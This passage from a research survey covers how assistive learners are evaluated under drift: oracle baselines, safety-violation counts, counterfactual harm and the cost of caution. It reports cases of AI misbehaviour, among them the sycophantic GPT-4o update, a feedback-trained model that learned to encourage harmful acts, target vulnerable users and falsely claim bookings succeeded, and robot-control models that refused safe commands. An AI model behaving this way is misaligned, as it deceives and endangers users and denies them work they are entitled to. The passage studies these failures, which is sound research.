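This division is only approximate, because part of the 252 is also unavoidable. A fairer oracle would have to detect the change from the same evidence as the learner. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) uses such an oracle, which is given exactly the learner's history and picks the available action with the lowest expected cost. Any remaining gap is due to how the learner uses its evidence. However, this oracle requires someone to specify how changes arise and how likely they are, and if that model is wrong, the oracle may be a poor standard too.

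### Aiming at a safe baseline and the best strategy

An assistant's designers may want two things at once: never to do much worse than a trusted routine, and to benefit if something better turns up. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, present an algorithm for this, COMPASS-Hedge. Its baseline could be a standard medical protocol, for instance. It also runs Hedge, a well-known algorithm that gives each strategy a weight and moves weight towards those with the lowest losses so far. In each round, it mixes the two:

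action probabilities = *α* × Hedge's probabilities + (1 − *α*) × baseline's probabilities

The algorithm changes *α* as evidence comes in:

1. It sets a budget for Hedge's regret, starting at 2, and sets *α* to 1 divided by the budget.
2. If the baseline has done worse than the best strategy by more than twice the budget, *α* roughly doubles, up to a maximum of 1, and Hedge starts afresh. This begins a new phase.
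3. If Hedge's own regret exceeds the budget, the budget at least doubles and *α* drops back to 1 divided by the new budget.

The algorithm's total loss to the baseline stays limited because it can take more risk only after gaining enough on the baseline. In phase *k*, it can lose less than 2ᵏ⁻¹ to the baseline, and it must gain at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2 in that phase before moving to the next. In the fourth phase, for example, it can lose almost 8, but it starts that phase at least 1 ahead overall, so its total loss is under 7. In general, the total loss in phase *k* is under 2*k* − 1, and the number of phases grows only with the logarithm of the regret.

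Hu and colleagues prove that regret against the baseline over a whole run is at most of order log²*T*. Regret against the best of *A* fixed strategies is at most of order √(*T* log *A*) log²*T*, even if an opponent picks the losses, provided the losses do not depend too strongly on the algorithm's past actions. If the losses come independently from one fixed distribution, the bound is of order log *A* log²*T* / *Δ*, where *Δ* is the gap in average loss between the best strategy and the runner-up. The algorithm does not need to know in advance which case applies.

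The protection is mainly valuable over long runs. Ignoring constants, log²*T* is about 48 for 1,000 rounds, while the √*T* of an ordinary learner is about 32. For a million rounds, log²*T* is about 191 and √*T* is 1,000.

The meal robot couldn't use COMPASS-Hedge as it stands, because the algorithm needs the loss from every option, including those it did not choose. Hu and colleagues point to finance, where every share's return is public. They tested the algorithm on daily data for S&P 500 shares from 2015 to 2024. Its regret against Nvidia, the best single share in hindsight, was lower than that of two versions of Hedge, and it stayed close to SPY, a fund that follows the market. In a separate adversarial game, its average regret fell towards zero, even with a poor baseline that would have led to high losses if followed blindly.

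Even with full feedback, neither guarantee would ensure a total loss close to 750 for the care home. Both compare the learner with "always hand over", which has a total loss of 1,000 and is both the natural baseline and the best fixed strategy over the 1,000 rounds. Safety here also means only that the learner's total loss is not much higher than the baseline's. The learner with 59 violations would therefore count as safe, because its loss is 2 above the baseline's.

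### Learners tested beside an oracle

No published experiment appears to run an assistive learner beside an oracle while the user population changes and report both safety violations and cost. The closest is a simulation in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where a system decides whether an AI or a human should classify each patient's tumour as benign or malignant.

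The patients came from a set of 569 real breast cancer cases. In the first 57 rounds, they resembled the AI's training data. In the next 57, Oliver and colleagues added noise and a constant shift to some of the measurements to imitate a new patient population. The AI was right about 98.2% of the original patients and 80.7% of the shifted ones. The simulated human was right about 88.0% of the original patients and 94.7% of the shifted ones. The only feedback the system received was whether the chosen classifier was right. Results are averages over 30 random orderings of the patients.

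BOT-Orch, their method, reached an accuracy of 99.3% and sent 19.2% of patients to the human. Its reported regret against the oracle was only 0.59 over the whole run, compared with 26.26 for UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that favours options with high or uncertain estimates. These regrets aren't directly comparable, because the underlying totals only add up if the penalty for a poor match between patient and classifier had a weight of 3 for BOT-Orch and 2 for UCB1. Accuracy is a better guide, and the figures for the two classifiers are enough to work out what several simple policies would have achieved:

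| Who classifies the patient | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Always the AI (calculated) | 89.5% |
| Always the human (calculated) | 91.4% |
| UCB1 (measured) | 91.9% |
| The AI before the change, the human after it (calculated) | 96.5% |
| BOT-Orch (measured) | 99.3% |
| Whichever is right about that patient (calculated, assuming independent errors) | 99.4% |

Like the meal robot's learner, UCB1 roughly matches the best fixed policy and falls well short of an oracle that knows when the population changes, though its result has a margin of 2.5 points either way.

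BOT-Orch does better than an oracle that knows about the change because Oliver and colleagues calculate its penalty from the patient's true diagnosis. This gives the method a strong hint about whether the AI will be wrong before it picks a classifier, and a real system would not have this information. Its near-zero regret is therefore very weak evidence of what a learner could achieve without the diagnosis. The experiment also does not count missed cancers separately from false alarms, and it reports how often the human was needed but does not penalise the use of the human's time.

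In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) ran a cleaner comparison but did not measure safety. They used ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. In each round, the assistant picked one of four answers for a user and saw only that answer's rating. After initial training, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy inverted some users' ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The oracle was user-aware because it always picked the answer with the user's highest rating. Their learner, PEARL, raises its uncertainty estimate where its prediction errors have been unexpectedly large. The greedy learner also updates, but it always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten passes through the data.

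| Users with inverted ratings | Oracle | PEARL | Greedy learner | No updates | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.875 | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

With half the users inverted, PEARL's gap to the oracle was 0.234. Most of that gap had little to do with the change, because PEARL's rating was only 0.040 higher when no users changed. The greedy learner's rating was 0.083 higher when no users changed. A comparison with the oracle alone would have greatly overstated the effect of drift.

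The average also didn't show which users were worse off. The greedy learner's regret was 0.190 for users who had stayed the same and 0.355 for those who had changed. PEARL's was 0.240 and 0.227 respectively, so it served the changed users much better than the greedy learner did and the others somewhat worse. These figures are based on how much people liked an answer, and a harmful answer counted as no worse than a dull one.

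*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks bursts of violations when a learner meets unfamiliar conditions but, by its own account, does not fully analyse how well the learner did its task. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) tested a feeding robot in simulation and with 19 people, and weighed successful bites against the workload created by the robot's questions. It tested how the robot handled foods it had not met in training, not how it handled changes in the people it fed.

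## What counts as a safety violation, and how violations are counted

In the care home, the learner that averages all its data has almost exactly the same cost as always handing over, yet about 59 people have an allergic reaction to its meals. Researchers can see this difference only if they count safety violations separately from cost. They first set *v*ₜ to 1 if the outcome of round *t* breaks the safety limit and to 0 otherwise.

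Someone has to write down the limit before violations can be counted. A limit can concern outcomes, like the meal robot's "no allergic reactions", or the assistant's conduct. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both in experiments where people in the US, the UK and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. It records how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. A model that tries to manipulate people and fails would break a limit on conduct but not one on outcomes.

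Serving soup to someone who wanted salad is a preference error, not a safety violation. Serving peanut sauce to a resident who loves it but has an allergic reaction an hour later is a violation, even though the meal matched the resident's preference. If the robot asks for a rating at the table, it will record that meal as a success. The 0-or-1 loss used by Liang and colleagues also can't distinguish a dangerous mistake from a harmless one.

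### Numbers, rates and severity

The number of violations over *T* rounds is *N* = Σ *v*ₜ, and the usual rate is *N*/*T*, though other denominators also make sense. The averaging learner has 58.6 violations on average in 1,000 rounds, or 5.9% of requests. It serves only 584 of those users, so 10% of its meals cause a reaction. Among the 225 allergic users who make a request, 26% have a reaction, which is the figure a resident with an allergy would want to know.

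The learner's rate per meal ends up near 10% because it stops serving once more than 10% of the people it has served have reacted. This happens whether the new group is slightly or extremely risky, so someone who monitored only that rate could not tell how bad the drift had been.

A simple count also gives a rash and a hospital stay equal weight. A severity-weighted sum, Σ *w*ₜ*v*ₜ, gives each violation a weight *w*ₜ based on its severity. If a rash has a weight of 1 and a hospital stay has a weight of 20, a robot that causes 20 rashes scores 20 and a robot that causes two hospital stays scores 40, although the first has ten times as many violations. These weights only cover violations, so comparing violations with hand-overs also requires a weight for each hand-over.

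### From counts to limits

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of limiting violations for learners that improve by trial and error. The table applies several of them, and a limit on the running average, to the meal robot over 1,000 rounds in which 5% of users have an allergy. E is the average over all possible outcomes, and P is a probability.

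| What the limit covers | Formula | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[*N*] ≤ 20 | Serve 400 users |
| Risk in each round | E[*v*ₜ] ≤ 0.02 for every *t* | Serve with a probability of at most 40% each time |
| Each round, with certainty | P(*v*ₜ = 0) = 1 for every *t* | Never serve |
| Any violation at all | P(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 | Serve one user |
| Total, with certainty | P(*N* ≤ 20) = 1 | Serve until the 20th reaction, then always hand over |
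| Running average | *N*/*T* ≤ 0.02 after every round *T* | Serve only if one more reaction would keep the average within 2%, so never before round 50 |

The limit on any violation is much stricter than its 5% makes it look, because the first meal uses up the whole allowance. Conversely, a robot that takes a 2% risk in each of 1,000 rounds is practically certain to have at least one violation. The two kinds of limit are related by an inequality:

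P(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ E[*N*]

The probability of at least one violation in a run can't exceed the expected number of violations, because every run with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. Over 1,000 rounds with a risk of 1 in 20,000 per round, the expected count is 0.05, so the bound is 5%, close to the true probability of 4.9%. With a risk of 2% per round, the expected count is 20, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. Wachi and colleagues note that designers sometimes limit the expected count because the probability itself is hard to work with. This also limits the probability, but it can be stricter than necessary.

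The most popular limit in their survey caps the expected total of violations, with later violations counting for less. Each round multiplies the weight by a discount factor, *γ*. With *γ* = 0.99, a violation in round 501 counts less than 1% as much as one in round 1. If a designer applied this limit over the robot's whole working life, violations after the new residents arrived would barely count towards it.

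Drift also affects the other limits. A robot that serves 40% of users to keep its risk at 2% has a risk of 16% per round as soon as the allergic share jumps to 40%. The robot can still enforce the last two limits in the table under any drift, since it only has to count reactions it can see. But neither limit prevents a burst of reactions. After 500 rounds without a violation, a 2% limit on the running average permits ten reactions in the next ten rounds.

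### Two robots with the same average

Suppose two care homes each count 20 violations in 1,000 rounds. In the first, the robot misses one allergic user every 50 rounds. In the second, a register lists everyone's allergies, and the robot makes no mistakes until new residents, who aren't yet on the register, move in after round 500. The robot serves 50 of them, and 20 react before a carer updates the register.

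*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* offers three measures that tell such cases apart:

- The peak rate is the highest share of violations in any *W* consecutive rounds: maxₜ (1/*W*) Σ *v*ₖ, where *k* runs from *t* − *W* + 1 to *t*.
- The early rate is the share of violations in the first *H* rounds after a change, averaged over all changes.
- The tail rate is the same for a window that begins some time after the change.

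| Measure | Steady robot | Robot with the register |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in 1,000 rounds | 20 | 20 |
| Overall rate | 2% | 2% |
| Peak rate over 50 rounds | 2% | 40% |
| Early rate, rounds 501–550 | 2% | 40% |
| Tail rate, rounds 651–750 | 2% | 0% |

The first home needs a better way to identify allergic users, while the second needs to register people before they eat. More training on the second home's existing residents would not have helped.

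The paper used these measures on a simulated car merging into motorway traffic, with ten runs of 20,000 steps for each method. Its method forecasts how far traffic conditions will shift and compares the forecast with the shifts the car recovered from in earlier trials. If the forecast is larger, the car gets a penalty for risky actions, and a "shield" replaces any action that looks too dangerous. The penalty and shield together cut the early rate from 6.9% to 4.4%. The shield alone did better on the peak and tail rates, cutting the peak rate from 8.4% to 3.4% and the tail rate from 7.0% to 3.1%.

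These figures are of little use for measuring recovery from a single change, because traffic conditions switched with a probability of one half at every step. The early window of 1,000 steps therefore contained about 500 further switches. The ordinary learner's early and tail rates were almost identical, at 6.9% and 7.0%, as expected if the two windows covered similar conditions.

### A bound based on the size of the change

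The same paper includes a result that links violations to drift. A context *κ* is a list of numbers that describes current conditions, and *δ* is the distance between the old context and the new one. For a policy adapted to the old context:

P(*v*ₜ = 1) ≤ *α* + *Lδ*

Here *α* is the probability of a violation before the change and *L* is a constant. The result assumes Lipschitz continuity, a smoothness condition under which a change of *δ* in conditions changes the probabilities of what happens next and the safety cost by at most a fixed multiple of *δ*. Since the policy stays the same, only these changes can add risk, so the extra risk is at most *Lδ*.

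The care home fits the formula if the context is the allergic share. For a robot that serves everyone, *α* is 0.05, *δ* is 0.35 and *L* is 1, so the bound is 0.40, which equals the new risk. The bound is less informative when the allergic share falls. If it fell from 40% to 5%, the bound would be 0.75, because it depends on how far conditions moved and not on whether they improved.

The smoothness assumption is harder to apply to individual users. Suppose a meal contains 10 mg of peanut protein, and a resident reacts if they tolerate less than that. If their tolerance falls from 10.1 to 9.9 mg, the probability of a reaction goes from 0 to 1 over 0.2 mg, so *L* must be at least 5 per milligram. A fall from 10.01 to 9.99 mg requires an *L* of at least 50. Smaller falls across the threshold require still larger values, so no finite *L* covers every case and the assumption fails. The home could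 round tolerances to whole milligrams and set *L* to 1, but then a change of 3 mg would give a bound of 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

Averaging over many residents can restore the smoothness. If at most 2% of them have a tolerance within any given 1 mg range, lowering everyone's tolerance by 1 mg adds at most two percentage points to the risk, and *L* is 0.02. The bound can therefore make sense for a population without being useful for the particular resident being served.

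The theorem uses the distance between true contexts, but the car's software measures the distance between its own estimates of them. If new residents look the same as the old ones to the robot, the estimated distance may be zero on the day they arrive, even though the risk has already risen eightfold.

Even a correct bound covers only one round. The averaging learner keeps serving for 84 rounds after the change, at a risk of 0.40 per round, which adds 33.6 violations in the second half. The size of the change limits the risk per round, but the number of rounds depends on how fast the learner adapts.

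### Harm compared with a default action

So far, a reaction counts as a violation whatever would have happened without the robot. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparison with a default action. If *U*(*a*) is how well off the user is after action *a*, and *U*(default) is how well off the same user would have been after the default action, then:

expected harm of *a* = E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(*a*))]

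The expected benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped, and benefit minus harm is the ordinary difference in average utility.

They illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an objective that measures only survival would score them equally. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without treatment, whereas treatment 1 kills no one. Treatment 2 offsets these deaths by saving more patients who would have died (40% of all patients, compared with 30% for treatment 1).

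In a second example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, because the trade doesn't reduce variance, and prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. An assistant that subtracts expected harm from the return, with leaving the investment alone as the default, never lowers her expected return. Depending on how heavily it weighs harm, it either makes the $10 trade or enlarges the investment.

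Giving up a little benefit can sometimes prevent a lot of harm. Richens and colleagues applied the definition to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that worked best on average, a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

Harm is hard to count because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared under both the chosen action and the alternative. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) distinguish the harm rate, the share of people who do worse than under a reference action, from the harm value, which also measures how much worse they do. In their invented example of four patients with two decisions each, always operating gives a total outcome of 30 and harms half of the cases, while operating only at the first decision gives 29 and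 harms a quarter.

To estimate a harm rate from real data, they have to assume a correlation between each person's two possible outcomes, which cannot be estimated from the data. Suppose surgery is better than medication by 1 on average, and the outcomes of both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their formula gives a harm rate of 24% if the correlation is 0, about 1% if it is 0.9 and 30% if it is −0.9. They recommend trying a range of correlations. The meal robot example doesn't need this assumption because the default is a carer who handles every hand-over safely, so anyone who reacts to the robot's meal would have been fine with the carer.

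### Why a score based on outcomes can fail after a change

A designer might hope to avoid these comparisons by penalising outcomes that usually involve harm. In the medical example, the designer could penalise a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1. An agent trained with these penalties would choose treatment 1, as a harm-averse doctor would.

Now suppose the treatments swap roles, so that treatment 1 kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 fails to help 40%. Both survival rates are still 80%. However much new data the agent retrains on, it will still choose treatment 1, which is now the one that kills people, because the score penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily.

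Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem has the following premises:

1. The agent maximises the average of a score that depends only on the action, the situation and the actual outcome.
2. There is a default action and at least two others. For any two of these three, the user prefers the best outcome of one to the worst outcome of the other, so no action is better regardless of what happens.
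3. A known causal model describes a single decision, with no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

Some change in how actions lead to outcomes therefore makes the score "strictly harmful". That is, a policy with the best possible score can choose an action even when another would give the user at least as much utility on average with less expected harm.

The theorem proves that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. The jump from 5% to 40% in the care home is not such a change, because the robot correctly hands over when it follows the cost table. The theorem also doesn't apply to the meal robot, which has only two actions. A companion theorem needs only one action besides the default, but it covers only the case where the score is the user's own utility. In that case, the harmful choice always involves a tie, because the agent would already have picked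 any alternative that was better on average. For the meal robot, the tie occurs when exactly 10% of users have an allergy. Serving and handing over then have the same average cost, but only serving harms anyone, so the robot can avoid the harm by handing over whenever there is a tie.

Other scores can produce something worse than a tie. Richens and colleagues give the example of choosing a drug dose with a penalty for variable results. In the original data, this penalty favours lower, less harmful doses. If conditions change so that results vary widely among untreated patients and less among treated ones, the same penalty favours a dose that does more harm and less good than the dose with the best average result.

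An agent that directly subtracts expected harm avoids strictly harmful choices in every environment the theorem covers. But it needs a correct causal model of the new environment to do this, and a learner may not have one just after a drift.

### The dispute over the default

In the care home, the amount of harm depends on the default. If the default is to hand over, the robot harms every allergic user it serves. If carers used to give everyone the same meal without checking, and that practice is the default, the robot causes no harm by serving the meal, even though the number of allergic reactions is the same in both cases.

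Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a rival definition, under which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being and some alternative would have led to a better outcome. They describe a system that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do on average, but misses one that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a doctor would have done. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and they consider making such disagreements explicit a strength of their definition.

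Richens and colleagues also leave people to choose the default. They compare it to the control group in a medical trial, which researchers have to choose before they can describe a drug's effect. The natural default for a doctor with a duty to treat is treatment, so a doctor who does nothing has harmed the patient. A passer-by who does nothing has only failed to help, because the natural default in that case is no treatment.

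Richens and colleagues object to how the rival definition of harm, from Beckers and colleagues, treats causes. In one example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. Under the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the definition allows a comparison with a rescue attempt in which the second sniper holds fire. Richens and colleagues compare the officer's decision with what would actually have happened if he had tried, and find no harm.

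Neither side can calculate the right default, and the philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, would rather replace the concept of harm altogether. An assistant's designer can't wait for this debate to be settled. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) let users write the rule themselves. In their system, a person and an AI exchange lists of possible answers over several rounds. Counterfactual harm occurs if the AI's list omits the correct answer although the person "had" it, and the user decides what counts as having it. Suppose a doctor lists the right diagnosis in the first round and drops it in the second, when the AI omits it too. This counts as harm if the user's rule covers everything the doctor has ever listed, but not if it covers only the doctor's current list.

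The system counts at most one violation per problem and aims to keep the running average below a chosen limit. It stayed below the limit in simulated medical diagnosis and with real people solving picture puzzles, even as their behaviour changed during the experiment. The system's conformal method, which adjusts the AI's lists after each problem, needs someone to reveal the correct answer every time, so it would not work with one-sided feedback like the meal robot's.

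### When users approve of unsafe behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Testers from the public liked the update, but the company soon withdrew it. The model had become sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI that single-mindedly pursues human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its safety concerns.

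The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI put more weight on the users' response and completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and the next day the company began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

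OpenAI had no *v*ₜ for sycophancy because no pre-release test tracked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm done by malicious users. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, so giving it more weight may catch advice that people come to regret but won't catch harm that they never connect with the advice.

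The episode is the clearest public example of approval and safety moving in opposite directions, and it involved the same kind of feedback that an online learner would rely on. However, the assistant changed rather than its users, the model didn't learn round by round, and OpenAI published no count of harmful replies.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced the same split in simulation five months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. When the model acted as a therapist for people who wanted approval for drug use or violence, it learned to encourage them. When it acted as a booking agent and its booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and rated the false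 claim higher.

In one experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else. If such a model harmed all of these vulnerable users and nobody else, its violation rate would be 100% within that group but only 2% overall. The model trained with these 2% scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

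Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by casting doubt on the trip.

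Language models played all the users in this study, and Williams and colleagues call one of their setups unrealistic. However, experiments with people also provide evidence for the basic incentive. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered scenarios of conflict with another person. Sycophantic replies raised their rating of the response by 0.63 points and their willingness to use the AI again by 0.82, but lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34. A system that learned from the first two measures would become more sycophantic.

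The way a model talks can also affect its accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief.

The problem can begin before models are trained on approval. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of 30 model families and variants from different stages of training. They gave each version a moral question and a ready-made first answer, then measured how much more often it abandoned that answer when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. Most models already gave in to pressure before the final stages, when developers train them on instructions and preferences. Those stages raised the tendency in some models and lowered it in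 others, typically by about 11 percentage points.

The averages were similar, but results differed widely between individual questions. One question concerned someone who put peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend was deathly allergic to nuts. The model Hermes-3 had a 12% probability of abandoning its answer after a neutral remark and a 94% probability after the user stated the opposite opinion. Models built from the same base abandoned their answers on different questions if their later training differed. Huang and Cai could therefore predict a released model's weak points much better from its own previous training stage than from a sibling model built from the same base. For Tülu-3 70B, 90% of the questions flagged using the previous stage were among the model's weakest, compared with 50% of those flagged using a sibling.

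## What safe behaviour costs, and how cost is weighed against violations

A robot that hands every meal request to a carer never causes an allergic reaction. But it takes up a carer's time in all 1,000 rounds of the main scenario, including 775 in which the resident could have eaten the meal safely. To judge whether an assistant is too cautious, researchers have to count these handovers and decide how many are justified to prevent one violation.

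### What experiments charge for

Wrong actions cause the most obvious losses, but questions, interventions and hand-overs also take up people's attention. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* that frequent requests raise an operator's workload, while late ones can lead to long downtime or a failure that nobody can repair.

*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measures robot time and human time separately, stopping the session clock while a person is helping. It reports robot time, joint travel and human time per successful attempt for two rules for robot practice. The first rule needed 50 seconds of robot time and 2.3 seconds of human attention per success, while the second needed 57 seconds and 10.4 seconds. The first also needed less joint travel, so it did better however the three measures are weighted, although most of the second rule's human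 time had causes other than the rule itself.

An exchange rate becomes necessary when the robot has to decide whether to ask for help. In a check on recorded data, the paper had the robot ask only if:

50 × (chance of success from a fresh start − chance of success now) > *λ* × 8.8

A success is worth 50 seconds of robot time, a person needs 8.8 seconds to reset the scene, and *λ* is the value of a human second in robot seconds. When *λ* is 1, help is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 17.6 percentage points. When *λ* is 3, the threshold rises to 52.8 points.

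### Three common measures

Feedback frequency, as Liang and colleagues define it, is the share of *N* tasks in which the user gave any feedback, before or after the action:

feedback frequency = (number of tasks with feedback) / *N*

Feedback frequency counts one answer the same as ten, so it doesn't show how much work the user did. A low value can mean that the agent knows its users well, or that it is wrong and doesn't ask. In one set of experiments, an agent that could get feedback only by asking questions before it acted rarely asked any after its users' preferences had changed, although it was systematically wrong.

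Intervention percentage is the share of the robot's working time in which a human supplies the action. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) used it to measure human effort in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. In their simulation, a robot placed a cup where an expert wanted it, and the expert then changed the location. With their method, the expert intervened about 20% of the time before the change and about 60% in the session when it happened. With a rival method, the figure stayed near 30%, but the robot adapted more slowly. The percentage alone would not have shown this, but Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the robot's actions and paths differed from the expert's. The percentage also gives a small correction the same weight as an urgent rescue.

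Liang and colleagues' average cumulative personalisation error is the average error rate so far, where *PE*ₛ is the share of tasks the agent gets wrong in iteration *s*:

*ACPE*ₜ = (1/*t*) Σ *PE*ₛ, where *s* runs from 1 to *t*

An agent that gets 60% of tasks wrong in the first iteration and 10% in each of the next nine has the same average error rate, 15%, as one that gets 10% wrong in each of the first nine and 60% in the last. The average doesn't show that the first agent has recovered and the second has just started to fail. It also leaves out how serious the errors were and how many questions the agent asked to avoid other errors.

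### Needless refusals

None of these measures has a separate entry for refusing a safe request. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, do count such refusals. They tested language models that control a humanoid robot by choosing its actions, with five safety rules in the instructions. Each decision falls into one of four levels. If a person is less than a metre away, for example, the robot may move at no more than 30% of its maximum speed:

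| Level | Meaning | Response to "move at 60% speed" |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Correct compliance | Moves at 30% |
| C2 | Overcompliance | Refuses to move |
| C3 | Undercompliance | Moves at 50% |
| C4 | Full violation | Moves at 60% |

Each model went through ten sessions of 100 scripted commands with made-up sensor readings. In five sessions, the model saw the full conversation, and in the other five it saw only the latest 20 messages and a summary of the rest. The table counts decisions at levels C3 and C4.

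| Model | Year of release | Violations with full history | Violations with shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 156 | 51 |

None of the four models had both zero violations and zero overcompliance. Gemini had no violations with the full history, but it slowed down, as the rule allows, in an average of only 1.8 of 17 suitable situations per session and refused to move in the rest. All four models are old by late 2026, especially GPT-4o-mini, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

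In four of the five sessions with the full history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing for up to eight turns after a disconnected camera had come back on. It did this in none of the sessions with the shortened history. Shortening the history removed an outdated reason for caution, but it also nearly doubled this model's violations, most of which were breaches of the speed limit near a person.

Bajrami and colleagues also calculate a summary score, the share of safety-relevant decisions at level C1. This score weights a needless refusal the same as full speed next to a person. They report violations separately, which matters because a model can avoid violations by doing very little. In a follow-up simulation, the larger Qwen3 30B had no violations but refused 62% of commands outright.

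Telling a model to be careful can also make it safer but less likely to finish its task. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, four hazardous tasks for a simulated robot arm. When the instructions stressed safety, the share of attempts that ended safely rose from 66% to 73%, but the share that ended safely with the task done fell from 59% to 21%.

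### What a question is worth

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out when a robot that has just failed should ask a person for the cause. They measure costs in retries. The right repair costs 1, the wrong one costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If *p* is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, then:

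expected cost of acting = 11 − 10*p*

expected cost of asking = 6 − 1.5*p*

The second formula includes *p* because the robot must rely on its own diagnosis when a reply is useless. The robot should ask if *p* is below about 0.59. This threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna tested six small open models, and none adjusted how often it asked to the price in this way. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time at every price, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the price was low. They conclude that a robot should decide when to ask based on measured accuracy and stated costs, not the model's own confidence.

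An assistant used over a long period must also decide when to stop asking questions. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies this decision in a toy bandit problem. The problem builds on a model from *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), in which the learner also chooses between teachers who differ in reliability and price.

In the toy problem, each option produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability *φ* and outcome 0 otherwise. The human values outcome 1 from that option at *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, and outcome 0 at 1 − *θ*. The agent sees the outcomes but never the reward, which averages:

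*φθ* + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *θ*)

An option that produces outcome 1 with probability *φ* = 0.9 has an average reward of 0.74 if *θ* is 0.8, but only 0.26 if *θ* is 0.2. The agent can't tell these cases apart by watching outcomes. It can ask the human about an option at a cost of 1, and the human says yes with probability *θ*.

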